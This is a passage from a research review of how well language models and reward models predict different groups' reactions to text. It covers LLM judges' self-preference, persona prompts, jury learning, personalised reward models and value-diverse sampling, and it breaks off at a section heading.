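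Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested every answer option, right and wrong, in both positions, so the extra confidence can't be due to better answers. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the overconfidence without retraining. But the study covered only questions with correct answers, so it leaves open whether the same happens in subjective tasks.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on self-preference from a creative task. Ten models each repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Since the models wrote no prose, they couldn't favour their own writing style. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's highly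 too. Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference after accounting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges whose scores barely varied.

They then labelled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, regardless of who had made the selection. In a follow-up with full research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. These results are a reason to ask for the forecast in a fresh conversation, without saying who wrote the text.

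When a model judges its own output in a fresh conversation, the output is no longer labelled as the model's own, but it still has the model's style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger self-preference for outputs that judges recognised as their own, especially in coding. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. But *UDA* (2025) found that some models underrated their own answers to a set of open-ended chatbot requests, with the bias ranging from −38% to +90%.

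Self-preference may arise partly because a model's outputs contain the kind of content it favours. A model that favours religious consolation may both include it in a note and overestimate how many readers will welcome it, even if it doesn't identify the note as its own. Using a different model for the forecast could help, unless both models favour the same content.

A model may also rate its own work highly because the work is good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore argue for comparing a judge's scores with an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings. To test for self-preference in forecasts of a group's reaction, researchers could ask churchgoers to rate notes by several models, then check whether each model overestimates the satisfaction rate more for its own notes than for other models' notes. The self-preference studies cited here measured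 models' own verdicts or their confidence in an answer, so the size of the bias in group forecasts is unknown.

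## How accurate are predictions made by prompting alone?

The two most direct tests of prompted predictions seem to contradict each other. Amin and colleagues found that one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five ratings from members of the target group. Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling a model whose judgment to imitate often made its predictions worse, especially for Black raters. Both studies mainly used human-written text, such as online comments, tweets and emails. Most of the other evidence comes from opinion surveys. Of the results below, only those from the chatbot conversations in DICES involve text written by a model.

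### One estimate or a few raters?

Averaging more guesses about a group's reaction removes some kinds of error but not others. Amin and colleagues split the expected squared error of an average of k guesses into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Bias is how far the guesses are off on average, V is the variance of individual guesses, and γ is the correlation between different guessers' errors. Suppose people guess what share of women would find a comment toxic, and their guesses average 10 points too low, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Suppose also that their errors correlate at 0.3 because they share some misconceptions.

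| Guesses averaged (invented example) | Bias² | Correlated error | Reducible variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 22 points |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 16 points |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0 | 15 points |

If we choose women at random and ask each whether she finds the comment toxic, their ratings have no bias or correlated error, so a large enough panel will beat any guesser. But a panel of two or three is so noisy that a consistent guesser with a moderate bias can do better.

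Amin and colleagues tested this with their toxicity ratings of 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 55 men and 15 non-binary people rated each comment. A GPT model and people each estimated what share of a group would find a comment toxic. For all three groups, a single model estimate was more accurate than a single person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to guess too low, and women were especially inaccurate about men's judgments. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as averaging three to five direct ratings.

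That standard is lower than it may sound, because if the true rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a panel of three to five people would typically be off by 18 to 24 points. An estimate this rough could separate comments that offend almost everyone from those that offend almost nobody, but an editor couldn't use it to tell which of two drafts would satisfy 60% of readers and which would satisfy 70%.

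Asking the same model again hardly helps, because its estimates barely vary and nearly all of its error is bias. Averaging estimates from different companies' models reduced the error a little, though the average was often less accurate than the best single model. Changing the prompt mattered more. Adding definitions of toxicity generally made the GPT-OSS models more accurate, but adding three comments with their real ratings made GPT-5.1 less accurate.

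### Narrow groups and item-level gaps

Amin and colleagues used DICES to test predictions for narrower groups. Error rose in all 16 models as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black and Latine women. Some of the rise may be noise in the ratings, since this part of DICES has only 28 Black and Latine women at all education levels. But several models became more accurate as the target narrowed from Gen Z to Gen Z men, and then to Gen Z men with no education beyond high school.

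Error was also generally higher for less common groups. For example, it was higher for Black raters than for White raters. A shortage of ratings is unlikely to explain this difference, because DICES has almost as many Black raters as White ones.

Amin and colleagues also compared the predicted gap between two groups' judgments with the real gap for each comment, to check that models weren't just recognising comments that nearly everyone finds toxic. For women and men, the best model's predicted gaps correlated with the real ones at 0.34. The correlation was 0.27 for people who estimated their own group's judgments and 0.35 for people who estimated the other group's. These differences could easily be due to chance.

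Human estimates of the gaps between men's and non-binary people's judgments correlated with the real gaps at 0.31 and got the direction right for 68% of comments. Most models did much worse. DeepSeek-R1 32B, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 32B had correlations between 0.05 and 0.08. Only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close to the human result. The people had an advantage because they estimated the judgments of their own gender group.

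Even the human correlation is low, partly because the target is noisy. With 15 raters per comment, chance alone would typically move the rate among non-binary raters by about 10 points. Neither humans nor models could predict the gaps between women and non-binary people, who mostly agreed with each other.

### Does reasoning help?

Writing out intermediate reasoning before answering helps many current models with mathematics, but Amin and colleagues found that it often made their estimates of a group's judgment worse. When they read some of the reasoning, they noticed that models tended to drift from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic to deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity.

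Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary raters would find a comment containing the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic, reasoning that they weren't its target. The actual figure was 89%. The raters were presumably reacting to the comment's hostility, whoever it was aimed at.

In the cases examined, reasoning tended to lower the estimates, so whether it improved accuracy depended on how high a model's estimates were without it. Non-binary raters found the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B's average estimate was 79%, and reasoning made it more accurate. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano already averaged about 60%, and reasoning made them less accurate. GPT-5.1 predicted the gaps between women and men best with moderate reasoning effort (0.34) and less well with high effort (0.20).

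Other studies found that more reasoning had little effect. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, mostly surveys and behavioural experiments. A model scores 0 if it gives every answer an equal share and 100 if it matches people's answers exactly. More reasoning raised o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0 and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 40.8 to 39.5. The researchers suspect that step-by-step deliberation poorly matches the quick, rough way people often answer.

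Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, had three models answer 16 World Values Survey questions as each of 100 real respondents. On questions about gender and politics, GPT-4o mini chose the person's actual answer about 40% of the time, with or without reasoning. These models are all at least several months old, and newer ones may reason differently. Since the effect of reasoning varies so much, it makes sense to test a model with and without it on texts with known ratings before relying on either.

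### What does naming a group add?

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They used 43,402 ratings in which 971 people judged the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. Each model read a text and a question with five possible answers, and the researchers took its token probabilities as its predicted distribution of answers. They then added a profile, such as "you are Black", and checked whether the prediction moved closer to that group's ratings. They measured closeness with a similarity score based on earth mover's distance, where 1 is a perfect match.

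Without a profile, the models generally matched White raters and college-educated raters best. For instruction-tuned models, similarity was 0.047 higher for White raters than for Black raters, or about 0.19 points on the five-point scale. The exact size of this gap isn't reliable, because most texts had fewer Black raters than White raters. When the comparison used one random rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, but the instruction-tuned models still matched White raters best. The pattern for education was less stable. On offensiveness, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models best matched raters with a high school education or less.

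Adding a profile made almost no difference to the instruction-tuned models' average accuracy across all groups. But predictions improved slightly for White raters, men, and people with a college degree or a high school education, and got worse for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups, which fits the results for race much better than those for education.

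Black raters had the largest average loss for any single trait, at 0.033. On offensiveness, the loss was 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women, or about a third of a point on the rating scale. The interview format, which helped most models answer survey questions in the earlier comparison of persona prompts, made predictions slightly worse here.

The table shows why profiles made predictions less accurate. It compares how much a group's average rating differed from the overall average with how much the profile changed the instruction-tuned models' predictions, both converted to points on the five-point scale.

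| Task | Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Offensiveness | White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.11 | +0.12 |

The models predicted that women would find the comments more offensive than average, but the women who rated them did not. The models correctly predicted that Black raters would find the comments more offensive, but overestimated the difference. Raising the predicted offensiveness also moved the instruction-tuned models further from people's ratings in general. Most models' politeness ratings started out too low, so almost any increase made them more accurate, whichever group the profile named. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

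Occhipinti and colleagues blame instruction tuning, which turns a base model (one that only continues text) into an assistant. Profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models and helped every group on average. But the average gain was only 0.014, and even without profiles, instruction-tuned models were 0.077 ahead of base models. An instruction-tuned model is therefore still the better choice for accurate predictions, and leaving out the profile is worth considering. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones.

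Amin and colleagues also compared models before and after this kind of training. In Gemma 3 12B, average bias rose from about 1 point to 10, while variance fell by a factor of more than 30. In general, the trained models still gave more accurate single estimates, because the drop in variance outweighed the extra bias.

Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them where opinion was most evenly spread. The drop would be a serious weakness in a system meant to find contested outputs. However, the researchers read token probabilities from the base models and asked the instruction-tuned ones for percentages, so some of the difference may come from the method.

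### How both results can be true

Naming a group in the prompt can make a fairly accurate estimate worse. Here is an invented comment with the percentage of each group that would find it toxic.

| | White raters | Black raters |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate | 60% | 66% |
| Model's estimate for people in general | 70% | 70% |
| Model's estimate with the group named | 68% | 80% |

Naming the group reduces the error for White raters from 10 points to 8, but increases it for Black raters from 4 points to 14, even though the model correctly predicts that more Black raters would object. All of these estimates are still more accurate than polling three members of the group, which would typically be off by about 28 points. Amin and colleagues would count this model as a success, but Occhipinti and colleagues would count its estimate for Black raters when the group is named as a failure.

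The studies also differed in method and target. Amin and colleagues asked models to state a percentage, while Occhipinti and colleagues told models to answer as a member of the group and then measured their token probabilities. Earlier comparisons found that stated percentages were much more accurate. Occhipinti and colleagues also tested predictions of the full distribution of ratings, which is harder because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one rating may have a reasonable average and still match the distribution badly.

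The two studies also looked at different groups. The favourable result is for gender, and when Amin and colleagues tested race in DICES, their models also did worse for Black raters, so the studies conflict less than they appear to. But neither study compared percentages from the same models with and without a named group, which would show whether the harm comes from naming the group or from making the model play a role.

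*SimBench* comes closest to answering this question, because it asked instruction-tuned models for percentages. The five models in this comparison scored 1 to 5 points lower when predicting a specific group's answers than when predicting the general population's answers to the same questions. The drop was about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they were and about 1 point for gender, so predictions of how religious audiences will react to model outputs may also be less accurate. But the comparison used questions on which groups differed most, and it didn't test whether the general estimate would have matched each group better. The result therefore shows that specific groups are harder to predict, but it doesn't show that naming a group makes predictions less accurate.

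### Why simulated groups come out too similar

Occhipinti and colleagues found exaggerated differences between groups, but many survey simulations understate them. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, gave Mistral-7B, a small base model from 2023, questions from Pew surveys and described the respondent by two traits, such as age and party. Replacing both traits with another group's moved the predicted distribution towards that group's real answers by less than 2% of the model's total error. For an instruction-tuned version, the figure was 3.9%. In one example, the real answers of 18–29-year-olds and 50–64-year-olds differed by 11 points, but the model's predictions for the two groups differed by 1.7.

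The model did seem to contain some relevant knowledge. Robbani compared its internal activity for different groups and found that groups with similar opinions tended to have similar representations, especially groups defined by age and party or by education and income. But this held only on average over hundreds of questions. On any single question, neither the model's answers nor a predictor trained on its internal activity was much use for predicting which groups would agree most.

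A simple baseline was more accurate than both. It predicted each group's answer to a question by averaging the other groups' real answers. For groups defined by age and party, its average error was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the predictor and 0.300 for the model's own answers. The baseline had an advantage because it used real answers to the same question. This suggests that testing a draft on a few dozen readers of any kind may be more informative than using a detailed profile of the intended readers.

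Some differences between audiences disappear because each persona has to pick one answer. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) tested whether models that can process images could predict viewers' subtitle preferences. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles, compared with 14 of 27 English viewers. Every persona chose two lines, the majority preference in both groups, so the predictions showed none of the 48-percentage-point difference between them.

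*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that adding detail to personas made them less distinct from one another inside the model. The personas started with only an age and a gender, and the researchers then added details such as education, decision style and background. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between the personas' internal representations fell by 59%. The drop was larger in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

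The researchers also checked whether groups that disagreed strongly in real life disagreed strongly in simulation. The highest correlation was 0.30, for a base model on opinion surveys. For GPT-4o's predictions of how much people would like the look of a website, it was −0.37. The website result is more relevant here because it concerns reactions to something people were shown. But the researchers tested only pairs of groups with large disagreements, which makes a correlation harder to find, so the figures probably understate what the models can do.

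In a more practical test, the same team averaged the predictions of many personas to guess whether companies' tweets would get high or low engagement. Personas with only an age and a gender were right more often than detailed customer profiles, both for tweets and for click rates on marketing emails. Across industries, the average accuracy was 61.8% for the simple personas and 50.7%, close to chance, for profiles that experts had defined. These predictions were about a whole audience, so we can't tell from them whether the simple personas captured any differences between age groups.

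Models can also predict a realistic amount of difference between groups but assign it to the wrong groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested for this using four World Values Survey questions and more than 600 narrow groups. One score measured how close the predictions were to each group's answers. The other, called structure, measured whether the pairs of groups that differed most in reality also differed most in the simulation. Across 164 runs, the median was about 0.83 for closeness and 0.06 for structure, where 1 is perfect on both. These medians are weak evidence about the strongest models, because more than half of the runs used models that the researchers had retrained to answer like Germans or Mexicans, and only four used a recent proprietary model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

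### Do current models do better?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, has the best score in *SimBench*, 40.8 out of 100. Scores rose with model size and were highest for models that did well on tests of broad knowledge, so we expect newer models to score higher. Even the best models did very badly on a collection of joke ratings, one of the datasets closest to creative work.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. It gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how a particular group's answers would differ. In a sample of 382 differences too large to be sampling noise, the models got the direction right 79% to 83% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. When they did predict a difference, they got its direction right 87% to 88% of the time.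 A statistical model that applied each group's usual departure from the national result scored 77%.

The adjustments also made the predictions more accurate. In one set of later surveys, about 5.1% of the answers in the national result would have to change to match a typical group's result. The Claude models' adjustments reduced this to between 3.7% and 3.9%. But most of these questions had appeared in earlier surveys, and reusing each group's last known gap from the national result gave 4.1%. The Claude models may also have seen some of the published results in training. Imam sells a competing model, so he had no commercial reason to make Claude look good.

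Personas still predict poorly, even with recent models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models, including GPT-6-sol, answer questions on eight issues as 640 personas. The models got the direction of demographic differences right in only 29 to 51 of 110 comparisons. In a separate test with American personas, 97% to 100% of GPT-6-sol's personas gave the same answer on three of five questions, so groups could hardly differ on those questions.

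*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found similar compression in GPT-5.4-mini, whose simulated answers had about a quarter of the variance of real ones. On one question, the models predicted that between 56% and 86% of people would choose the middle category, but only 38% did. A prompt that predicts more individuals correctly can make the overall distribution less realistic. For example, if most people choose the middle answer, predicting it for everyone gets the most individuals right but removes all disagreement from the predictions.

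Imam's models had two advantages over these personas. They estimated percentages directly, and they were given the national results. We can't tell from these studies which mattered more, but a writer could copy both. For the religious condolence note, the writer could ask a mixed sample of readers for their reactions, give the model the overall satisfaction rate, and ask how far the rate among churchgoers would differ from it. Imam tested this approach only on surveys, where many questions recur and groups often keep the same opinions for years. Reactions to a new piece of writing may be harder to predict.

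## Does training on people's ratings give better predictions?

A model prompted without ratings relies on what its training text contained about an audience. Developers can instead collect ratings from real people and train a model on them or put some of them in the prompt. This usually improves predictions, but often by teaching the model what people like in general. The evidence that models can learn how one person's judgments differ from other people's is fairly strong for toxicity ratings and much weaker for choices between chatbot answers.

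### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts how toxic a particular person would rate a comment, much as film sites predict what score each viewer would give a new film. It was trained on a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people. The model represents the comment's text, the individual rater, and the rater's groups (such as gender, race and politics) as lists of numbers, then combines them to predict that rater's score. The numbers for groups let the model learn from similar raters' scores, and those for the individual record how that person differs from them.

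A moderator then describes a jury, such as six women and six men. The system picks twelve matching raters at random, predicts how each would rate a comment they haven't seen, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result, so a few badly predicted jurors have little effect.

A standard model that ignored who was rating was off by 0.90 points on average when predicting one person's rating of a new comment. A version that used only the rater's groups was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. About two-thirds of the improvement came from information about the individual, which fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that ID numbers help more than profiles. The standard model was least accurate for Black raters, and predictions for them improved the most of any racial group, with the average error falling from 1.12 to 0.65.

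Gordon and colleagues also tested jury learning on 550 comments, each rated by ten people. The average of its predictions for those ten people was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. But jury learning had the advantage of information about which ten people had rated each comment. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, even a forecaster who knew the whole population's average would miss the average of ten random people by about 0.28. Jury learning can do better because it can adjust its prediction when a particular ten are unusually strict. Gordon and colleagues give much the same explanation. The result shows that jury learning can predict the ratings of people whose past ratings it has, but not that it can estimate strangers' reactions a third more accurately.

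The choice of jury also matters. Online moderators who designed their own juries included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original data did, and their juries changed 14% of the system's decisions.

### Three ways to represent a person

Jury learning used a small language model trained on tweets. Later systems use larger models and represent people in three main ways.

| Approach | What the system stores about a person | Data it needs | What it does with a new person |
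|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised reward model | A list of learned weights | Choices by many people, labelled by person | Uses average weights, then adjusts them |
| Examples in the prompt | Some of the person's past judgments, perhaps with reasons | A handful of judgments | Waits for the first few judgments |
| Written value profile | A short description, such as "high tolerance for offensive language" | Past ratings to summarise, plus other people's ratings for training | Writes a profile from a few ratings |

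The same methods can represent a group by pooling its members' data. (Distributional reward models are different, because they predict the spread of ratings without identifying anyone.)

A standard reward model turns a request and response into a long list of numbers, e, and applies one set of weights to get a score. A personalised version gives each user u their own weights. Learning thousands of weights per person would take far too much data, so a method called LoRe builds everyone's weights from a small shared set of patterns, V. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's mixture of these patterns into a part that everyone shares, w, and a personal part, d_u:

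score for user u = e · V(w + d_u)

Setting d_u to zero gives one model for everyone, so comparing it with the personalised version shows how much personalisation adds. It added nothing measurable for 200 users in Community Alignment, a large dataset of choices between chatbot answers. The original reward model picked the preferred answer 64% of the time. Learning the shared part raised this to 67%, and adding the personal part changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same for people with at least 200 pairs of answers. Personalisation gave no reliable gain on PRISM either.

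To check that the method could find personal preferences, the researchers planted artificial ones in PRISM's data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real preferences could still be weaker, or take a form that the method can't detect. The lists of numbers all came from one reward model, which was trained to score a response the same way for everyone, so it may have discarded some of the features that people disagree about.

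Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in LoRe's published code. The code stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its stray brackets and quotation marks. Fixing this reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

### Do people prefer a model trained on their own choices?

Another way to test personalisation is to train a chatbot on people's preferences and ask the same people whether they like the result. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after they first rated chatbot replies. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model. Another was trained further on everyone's PRISM preferences, and a third also learned a separate representation of each user. The fourth received a written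 description of the user in its prompt.

| Model | First reply chosen as best | Rating compared with ordinary model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a representation of each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three-quarters of the gain in ratings came without any personalisation. Personalisation added another 1.5 points, a small but statistically significant increase. The model given a description of the user did worst largely because it wrote shorter answers, so the result is not strong evidence against describing users in prompts.

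Many papers on personalisation test their methods on simulated users, and *PRISM-X* shows why this is risky. The researchers had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the four models after reading that person's real conversations. Across all participants, the simulated rankings closely matched the real ones. But GPT-4o identified an individual's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o also reversed the order of the two trained models, the most important comparison for judging personalisation. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a newer simulator would need the same check against real people.

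### Learning from a few examples

*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can imitate someone from a few of their past judgments. Its 32 trained annotators made 4,200 comparisons of chatbot answers, judging either helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as an option. The annotators then watched replays of their sessions and explained their choices aloud. For each person, a model saw one to eight of these judgments and predicted 60 others.

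| Information about the person | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and clicks, timing and similar records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

These figures are averages over four models and four different numbers of examples. The largest gain was 9.9 percentage points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight harmlessness judgments and their explanations. The same setup gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. Examples from a different person helped much less, so the models learned something about the individual.

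However, the method was no better than always guessing each person's most common answer. When someone disagreed with the consensus, which happened on 20% to 23% of items, the method predicted their choice about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options.

The study's design may have made the models' predictions less accurate. He and colleagues balanced the examples between neutral and non-neutral judgments where they could, which hid how often each person chose "neutral". That rate was stable across the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.73 among the ten people who did both. Giving the model each person's rate might have improved its predictions.

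Personal examples did somewhat better with business ideas. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. Experts' agreement on exact scores was often close to chance. The researchers then gave LLM judges nine scored examples, either from the expert whose scores they had to predict or from other experts. The table shows the percentage of ideas in each expert's top half that the judge also put in its top half. Chance would give about 50%.

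| Quality | With other experts' scores | With the same expert's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | 66% | 64% |
| Need | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 49% | 67% |

The average gain was about four points, with large gains for technical validity and market size and a large loss for innovativeness. Experts agreed about innovativeness more than about most other qualities, so other people's scores were probably a better guide there. The results for GPT-5 mini were similarly mixed. Personal examples clearly improved its predictions of need and market size, hardly affected those of innovativeness, and made those of competitive advantage worse.

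One idea was to apply a patented way of customising software to medical records. The expert and the personalised judge both gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, while the judge shown other experts' examples gave it 4. Hirota and colleagues note that both judges described the idea in similar terms, so the personalised judge had learned how strictly the expert scores.

### Written profiles and groups based on ratings

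Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one model read some of a person's ratings and describe the values behind them. They trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from this description, then tested it on people who were not in the training data. They measured how much probability the second model gave to each person's actual answers, and how much this improved when the model had information about the person.

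Past ratings were the most useful information in the four largest datasets, and written profiles kept over 70% of that benefit. Three of these datasets covered hate speech, the safety of DICES conversations and US political opinions, while the fourth used moral values instead of people as "raters". Demographics added little except in the opinion survey, where people's politics helped predict their answers. Results for PRISM's chatbot preferences were too noisy for firm comparisons.

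Sorensen and colleagues then sorted people into clusters that shared a profile. In DICES, just two clusters kept 60% of the benefit of past ratings and predicted new raters' judgments better than grouping by country, the best demographic alternative. One cluster tolerated offensive language and the other reacted strongly to it. With four clusters, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups. But in the opinion survey, the clusters largely matched the divide between liberals and conservatives.

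This is evidence that groups based on past ratings can predict better than demographic groups. People can also read profiles and correct mistakes in them, which they can't easily do with a list of weights.

### Why ratings may reveal more than choices

Differences in how strictly people rate could explain why personal data helped a lot with toxicity but little with choices between chatbot answers. Suppose a strict reader rates two condolence notes 2 and 3, and a lenient reader rates them 4 and 5. Both prefer the second note, so asking which is better would not show that one reader is stricter. But if a rating of 4 or more counts as satisfied, the lenient reader is satisfied with both notes and the strict reader with neither.

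Jury learning and the DICES clusters used ratings of one item at a time, so their models could predict better by learning how strict each person was. Eldagla and colleagues used choices between two answers, in which strictness cancels out. Personal data might therefore help predict satisfaction even when it doesn't help predict which answer someone will prefer. But strictness can't be the whole explanation, because Hirota and colleagues found gains in predicting which ideas an expert would put in the top half. The studies also used different kinds of text, so a fair test would collect both ratings and choices from the same people on the same chatbot answers.

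### When all the answers are alike

Choices also reveal little if the answers on offer are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, people's choices can't show how much religious content matters to them, however many choices are collected.

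To find out how common the problem is, the team, mostly from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as travel advice or help with writing, and picked the best of four answers. One answer came straight from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three to express different values, with one from each end of a scale and one from the middle.

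Most of the requests measured people's positions on one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (personal autonomy). Choosing the traditional or survival answer scored 0, the balanced one 0.5, and the secular or self-expressive one 1. Each person's position on a scale was the average of their scores. In every country, most people were near the middle, but many were on each side.

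The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and GPT-4o scored their answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. They aligned with only 41% of people's scores.

The 41% figure is the share of people who, on each scale, scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model. It does not measure how many people would be satisfied with the models' answers. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone preferred the Llama answer. Chance affects people's scores too. If the requests were evenly divided between the two scales, each person made about seven choices on each, and someone who picked at random among the three selected answers would typically score about 0.15 from the middle. The models' consistent lean in one direction is therefore firmer evidence than the exact figure of 41%.

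Drawing several answers from the same model didn't solve the problem. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included a traditional one, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. If each answer independently had a 4% chance of being traditional, about 15% of sets of four would include a traditional answer, and it would take about 22 answers to raise the chance of getting one to 60%.

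Zhang and colleagues instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%, although they named neither kind in the prompt.

They then tested whether models could learn each of the four kinds of value from PRISM's requests. Training on ordinary answers barely changed the chatbot's behaviour, even when the answers came from 21 different models. After training on negatively correlated answers from one model, the chatbots expressed the target value better than the original in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers in the training data and judged the results, the test shows that varied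 answers make a preference easier to learn, but not that a model learned real people's preferences.

The team used the technique to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The median person made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personalisation in this dataset, so varied answers and more data per person don't seem to be enough on their own to make personalisation useful.

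### New people, small groups and new tasks

A personalised system has no data on a new user, and a few of that user's choices may not improve its predictions. Eldagla and colleagues adjusted their model for 60 new users. With five pairs of answers per user, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with only the weights shared across users, and even 50 pairs gave no improvement. The shared weights worked about as well for these people as for those in the training data. Someone writing for a large audience can mostly avoid the problem by collecting ratings from a random sample of its members, because they need to predict how the group will respond rather than each new reader.

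Pooled training can hide poor performance for small groups. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on different subsets of PRISM and Community Alignment. The models trained on Community Alignment predicted unseen choices much less well for people with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the cause may be how they were recruited rather than their education.

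Small groups often have too few raters to train a separate model for each group, but a few ratings can still correct a general judge. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that an LLM judge's score reflects what people think, distorted by features such as an answer's length. They use a small set of human ratings to estimate the distortion and remove it. This brought six judges closer to human ratings and improved their calibration. The method corrects scores to match people in general, but a team could fit a separate correction for each group.

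If the available raters are unrepresentative, *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes combining their ratings with those of simulated personas to estimate a system's overall quality. The estimate is valid if either the model that predicts human ratings from persona ratings or the weighting that corrects for the unrepresentative sample is good enough. A writer couldn't use this method directly to choose between two drafts, because the estimate is for the system as a whole.

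The evidence on new kinds of task is mixed. In *PRISM-X*, the trained models kept their advantage in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic the original data collection hadn't included. But when Eldagla and colleagues applied the shared weights from PRISM to Community Alignment, the weights predicted people's choices less accurately than the original reward model did.

One reason may be that reward models learn shortcuts. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their PRISM reward models relied heavily on which chatbot had written an answer, presumably by recognising its style. This shortcut works as long as people compare the same 21 chatbots, but it could fail on a new chatbot or when all the drafts come from one model.

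## Can a system tell which outputs people will dispute?

An editor with hundreds of drafts may only need to know which ones will divide readers, rather than how every audience will receive each one. Reward models seem to offer a way to flag these drafts without extra work, because they already score every response, and readers appear likely to disagree about two responses with nearly equal scores.

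### Why a near-tie is a poor flag

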